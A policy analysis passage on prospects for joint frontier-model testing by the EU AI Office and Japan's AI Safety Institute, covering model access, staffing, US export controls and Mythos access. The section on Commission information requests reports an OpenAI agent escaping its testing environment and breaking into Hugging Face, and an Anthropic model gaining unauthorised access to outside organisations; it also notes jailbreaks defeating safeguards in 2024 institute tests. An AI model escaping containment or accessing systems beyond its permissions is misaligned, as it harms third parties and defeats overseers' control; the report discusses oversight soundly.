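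These objections are convincing against legal recognition of model evaluations, at least until there are stable standards and approved evaluators. They are much weaker against accepting Japanese results as evidence, because the AI Office could still reject a poor report. Accepting results as evidence also provides most of the savings, since a company that designs its tests to satisfy the Code from the start can run them once in Japan and use the results on both sides.

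European methods may spread to Japan without any agreement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code's safety chapter might shape what the world expects of leading AI developers. J-AISI could still help companies planning to enter the EU by adding a short supplement to its guides. The supplement could list the four named risks, the conditions for independent evaluators, the access they need and the records to keep. The AI Office could comment on a draft, so that a developer in Tokyo would know before testing which results the Office was likely to find useful.

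## Would the two bodies have the models and the staff to test together?

The AI Office and J-AISI could start testing publicly available models together now, but testing unreleased models would be much harder. Most of the strongest models come from American companies, so access depends on those companies and, since the summer of 2026, on the US government. J-AISI is also short of people. In April it had 31 staff and could not yet build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, according to *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the Japanese Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening the institute.

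### Routes to a model

How testers access a model largely determines what they can learn about it. No signed arrangement covers shared access, so the last column is partly inference.

| Route | What testers can see | Could the other body use the same access? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight download | The weights and all the model's behaviour, including with its safeguards removed | Yes, each can download an identical copy if the licence allows it |
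| Public interface | Only the answers that pass the provider's filters; the provider can log the questions | Each can open its own account, but may need permission for tests that imitate attacks |
| Agreement with the developer | Whatever the developer offers, which may include an unreleased model | Only if the developer agrees |
| Legal demand by the AI Office | Up to the weights, the source code and the running system, with logging switched off | Not automatically; J-AISI would need the developer's consent or a role in the Commission's evaluation |

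J-AISI's agreements with developers are mainly about exchanging knowledge. The summary of the Anthropic agreement in Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) covers methods companies can use to evaluate models. The summary of the OpenAI agreement in Japan AI Safety Institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) also covers cybersecurity and safety in particular industries. Neither summary mentions access to unreleased models.

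The Japanese government wants more than this. Under the Cabinet Office plan, J-AISI would assess new products from companies that have signed memoranda with it. The plan also quotes a proposal from the governing Liberal Democratic Party that developers should commission J-AISI to test their most advanced models before release.

The AI Office might be able to bring in J-AISI's specialists as independent experts when it uses its legal powers to examine a model. They would have to declare J-AISI's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, which might rule them out for those companies' models, and they could not freely share the results with J-AISI. Asking the developer to give both bodies access would be easier. Each body could also arrange its own access and compare conclusions afterwards, as the UK and US institutes did.

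### The UK and US tests of 2024

In the best-documented case of two institutes testing unreleased models together, the UK and US institutes examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The US institute had signed agreements with both companies that August for access to major models before and after release. The UK institute had its own voluntary access, so neither institute relied on the other to get the models.

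The US and UK institutes ran separate but complementary tests on Sonnet and o1, covering biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The US institute gave each model 40 public hacking challenges. Sonnet solved 13, o1 solved 18, and the best comparison model solved 14. The UK institute used its own challenges, including private ones. The institutes also tried to break Sonnet's safeguards, and in most cases jailbreaks got past the version they tested.

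Both models are long obsolete, but the division of labour would suit the EU and Japan. Each body could keep its most sensitive questions private, and the two would need to share only the findings that the developer and their own rules allowed.

The American partner, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said it was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could affect its findings, while others think closer ties to the president might bring it more money.

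The UK institute's access to models is less secure than it looked. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests for the first time. Several news outlets reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share models with the institute until US authorities had assessed them.

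In October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access after all, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. The institute had also received Gemini 4 Argon, which Google has held back from public release over safety concerns. But *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute still has no legal power to demand a model and relies on developers' goodwill. J-AISI has no such power either, and it has far fewer staff and a shorter record of testing.

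### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, from its Mythos and Fable lines. The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026).

American users got access first when the restrictions eased. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that the US government had cleared more than 100 companies and institutions to use Mythos 5 by 27 June. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

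The AI Office's enforcement powers began a month later, but they would probably not have helped. A request from Brussels does not override US export law, and a company facing conflicting orders could keep its model off the European market. Washington can also apply pressure in other ways. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act in July.

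The ban encouraged developers outside the United States to promote their own models as alternatives. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Sakana AI of Tokyo and 360 Security of Beijing did so. A joint test of one Japanese and one European model, with the developers' consent, would depend much less on decisions in Washington. The two bodies would first have to check that neither product relied on an American model.

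### Who could use Claude Mythos?

Japan got access to Mythos before the EU did, with help from its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama. On 12 May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told her of plans to give the Japanese government and companies access within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries could use the model. Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* reports that Katayama confirmed the Japanese government and several financial institutions were among them.

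The EU had sought access for months. Anthropic had turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model.

Anthropic then agreed to let ENISA join its Project Glasswing, a programme for trying out Mythos before a wider release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). But Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to settle how to guarantee "secure access" at the European end.

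ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The US export controls came during those three months, so security arrangements may explain only part of the delay. ENISA also has access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026).

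None of this gave the AI Office and J-AISI a model to test together. ENISA supports DG CONNECT on cybersecurity but is a separate agency, and the accounts of Japan's access do not name J-AISI among the users. According to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026), the Japanese government wanted to use the model to strengthen its cyber defences. That is different from testing the model, because a bank can use Mythos to find flaws in its own software without learning how the model behaves when its safeguards fail.

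### The Commission's questions about safety incidents

In August, the AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent hacking incidents, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, 31 July).

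An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In another incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

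Unsatisfactory answers could lead to a compulsory evaluation. However, both incidents happened while the companies were testing their models, and lawyers quoted in the press argue that such testing falls under the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

If the lawyers are right, the AI Office's powers are weakest for unreleased models, the kind that the UK and US institutes examined by agreement with developers. The Commission could reply that a company already selling powerful models in the EU must manage their risks, and that poor containment during tests is evidence that it manages them poorly. No court is known to have settled the question. Until one does, the AI Office may need developers' cooperation before release almost as much as J-AISI does.

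### Staff, computing power and security

| | EU AI Office | J-AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 40 in the AI Safety unit | 31 in all, including people who also work elsewhere (April 2026) |
| Planned growth | 38 more people to monitor companies | 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, with a longer-term target of 200 |
| Outside help | Independent experts and contractors | National research institutes and companies such as NEC |
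| Computing power | No public figure known | A test bed and computing resources, from an ¥8.8 billion budget |
| Security | Strict rules for evaluators; no public account of its facilities is known | Plans to use Japan's security clearance system |

The AI Office has more specialists, and it can also pay for outside help. In 2025, the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. These posts may overlap with the 40 or so enforcement posts in its recruitment call.

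J-AISI's main problem has been a shortage of people and money. The Cabinet Office found that J-AISI mostly relied on work by others. NEC and other contractors, for example, developed its automated testing tool. J-AISI was not checking models for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunction. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), an economy ministry plan, also called its staff and budget too weak for its safety and security work.

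This assessment is a little out of date, because J-AISI has since published its own results on how well models write code for cyberattacks. It also has much more money. The ¥8.8 billion, from a supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, is nearly six times the US centre's $10 million a year at the Cabinet Office's exchange rate. But it is not a permanent annual budget, and part of it pays for work on robots.

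Staff may be harder to find than money. The Japan AI Safety Institute reports that limits on civil servants' pay make recruitment difficult. The Cabinet Office therefore asked ministries to lend it 13 people for one or two years each. Only one of them would work on cooperation with foreign institutes, so one busy official could easily end up handling a long programme with the AI Office.

The UK institute has more than 200 staff, about 90 of them specialists, and priority access to computing. Japan's prime minister has said the aim is to match that, but J-AISI would have to grow more than sixfold to do so.

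Computing power is a smaller obstacle for the kind of joint test the Network has already run. If every attempt in the July 2025 cybersecurity exercise had used its full token allowance, testing one model would have taken about 3 billion tokens (119 tasks × 10 attempts × 2.5 million tokens). That would cost about $3,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, or about $74,000 at $25. The staff needed to check translations, repair faulty tasks and read logs could well cost more.

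Tests of dangerous abilities need more equipment, because the institutes may have to run a model on their own secure servers and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Security is especially difficult for J-AISI, which describes itself as a "virtual organization" whose members work under different information-management policies. A developer would want to know who could open its files before sharing an unreleased model.

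### Is the AI Office too slow?

Critics argue that the EU has an ambitious law but too few people to enforce it. The Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, and the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies in August. A parliamentary question submitted after Mythos was unveiled concerned whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. ENISA's long wait for access also weakened the Commission's case.

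The Commission replies that it lacked the necessary powers until August. Virkkunen told the Parliament that after that date, information requests and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory", Agence Europe reported. In October, she cited the requests already sent as proof that enforcement had started.

This is a fair defence against the criticism about speed. The Office sent its first requests 22 days after its powers took effect, and rushing into a compulsory evaluation could produce a decision that fails in court. The criticism about resources is harder to dismiss. The UK institute has more than twice as many specialists as the Office has evaluators, and it does not have to enforce a law. The Office is also not publicly known to have carried out a compulsory evaluation.

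The risk for J-AISI is that enforcement will keep all the AI Office's evaluators busy, leaving none for joint testing. Joint work would be easier to justify if it helped with the Office's own cases, for instance by showing whether a model's safeguards are weaker in Japanese than in French.

### What they could test now

Open-weight models are the obvious place to start, and they are closer to the leading models than they used to be. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The two bodies could therefore learn something about current risks by testing open-weight models together. Testing these models also matters because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them.

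J-AISI has already tested GLM-5.2's ability to write attack code, so the AI Office could repeat that test to see whether it gets the same result. The two could then add tasks in Japanese and a few European languages, with J-AISI grading the Japanese answers and the AI Office running the agents. They could use J-AISI's free evaluation tool for chatbots and the Network's methods for agents. None of this requires an unreleased model or confidential company files, and a handful of people on each side could probably run a small version of this work.

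Both bodies can use public interfaces to test closed models that are already on the market. They should agree the tests with the provider first, so that it does not mistake the testers for attackers and block their accounts. They would also need to run the tests at the same time, since the provider can change the model without warning.

To test unreleased models or versions with fewer safeguards, the two bodies would need written consent that covers both of them, secure facilities and, for American models, probably the US government's approval. Studying how companies contain their own agents is even harder. The Hugging Face break-in began inside OpenAI's testing environment, and the two bodies could not learn how well OpenAI guards that environment by downloading a different model.

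The Japanese government's timetable suggests the same order of work. J-AISI is to build its testing environment and consider joint projects with other countries in fiscal 2026. Evaluations of chemical and biological weapons risks and the joint projects themselves are due by fiscal 2028.
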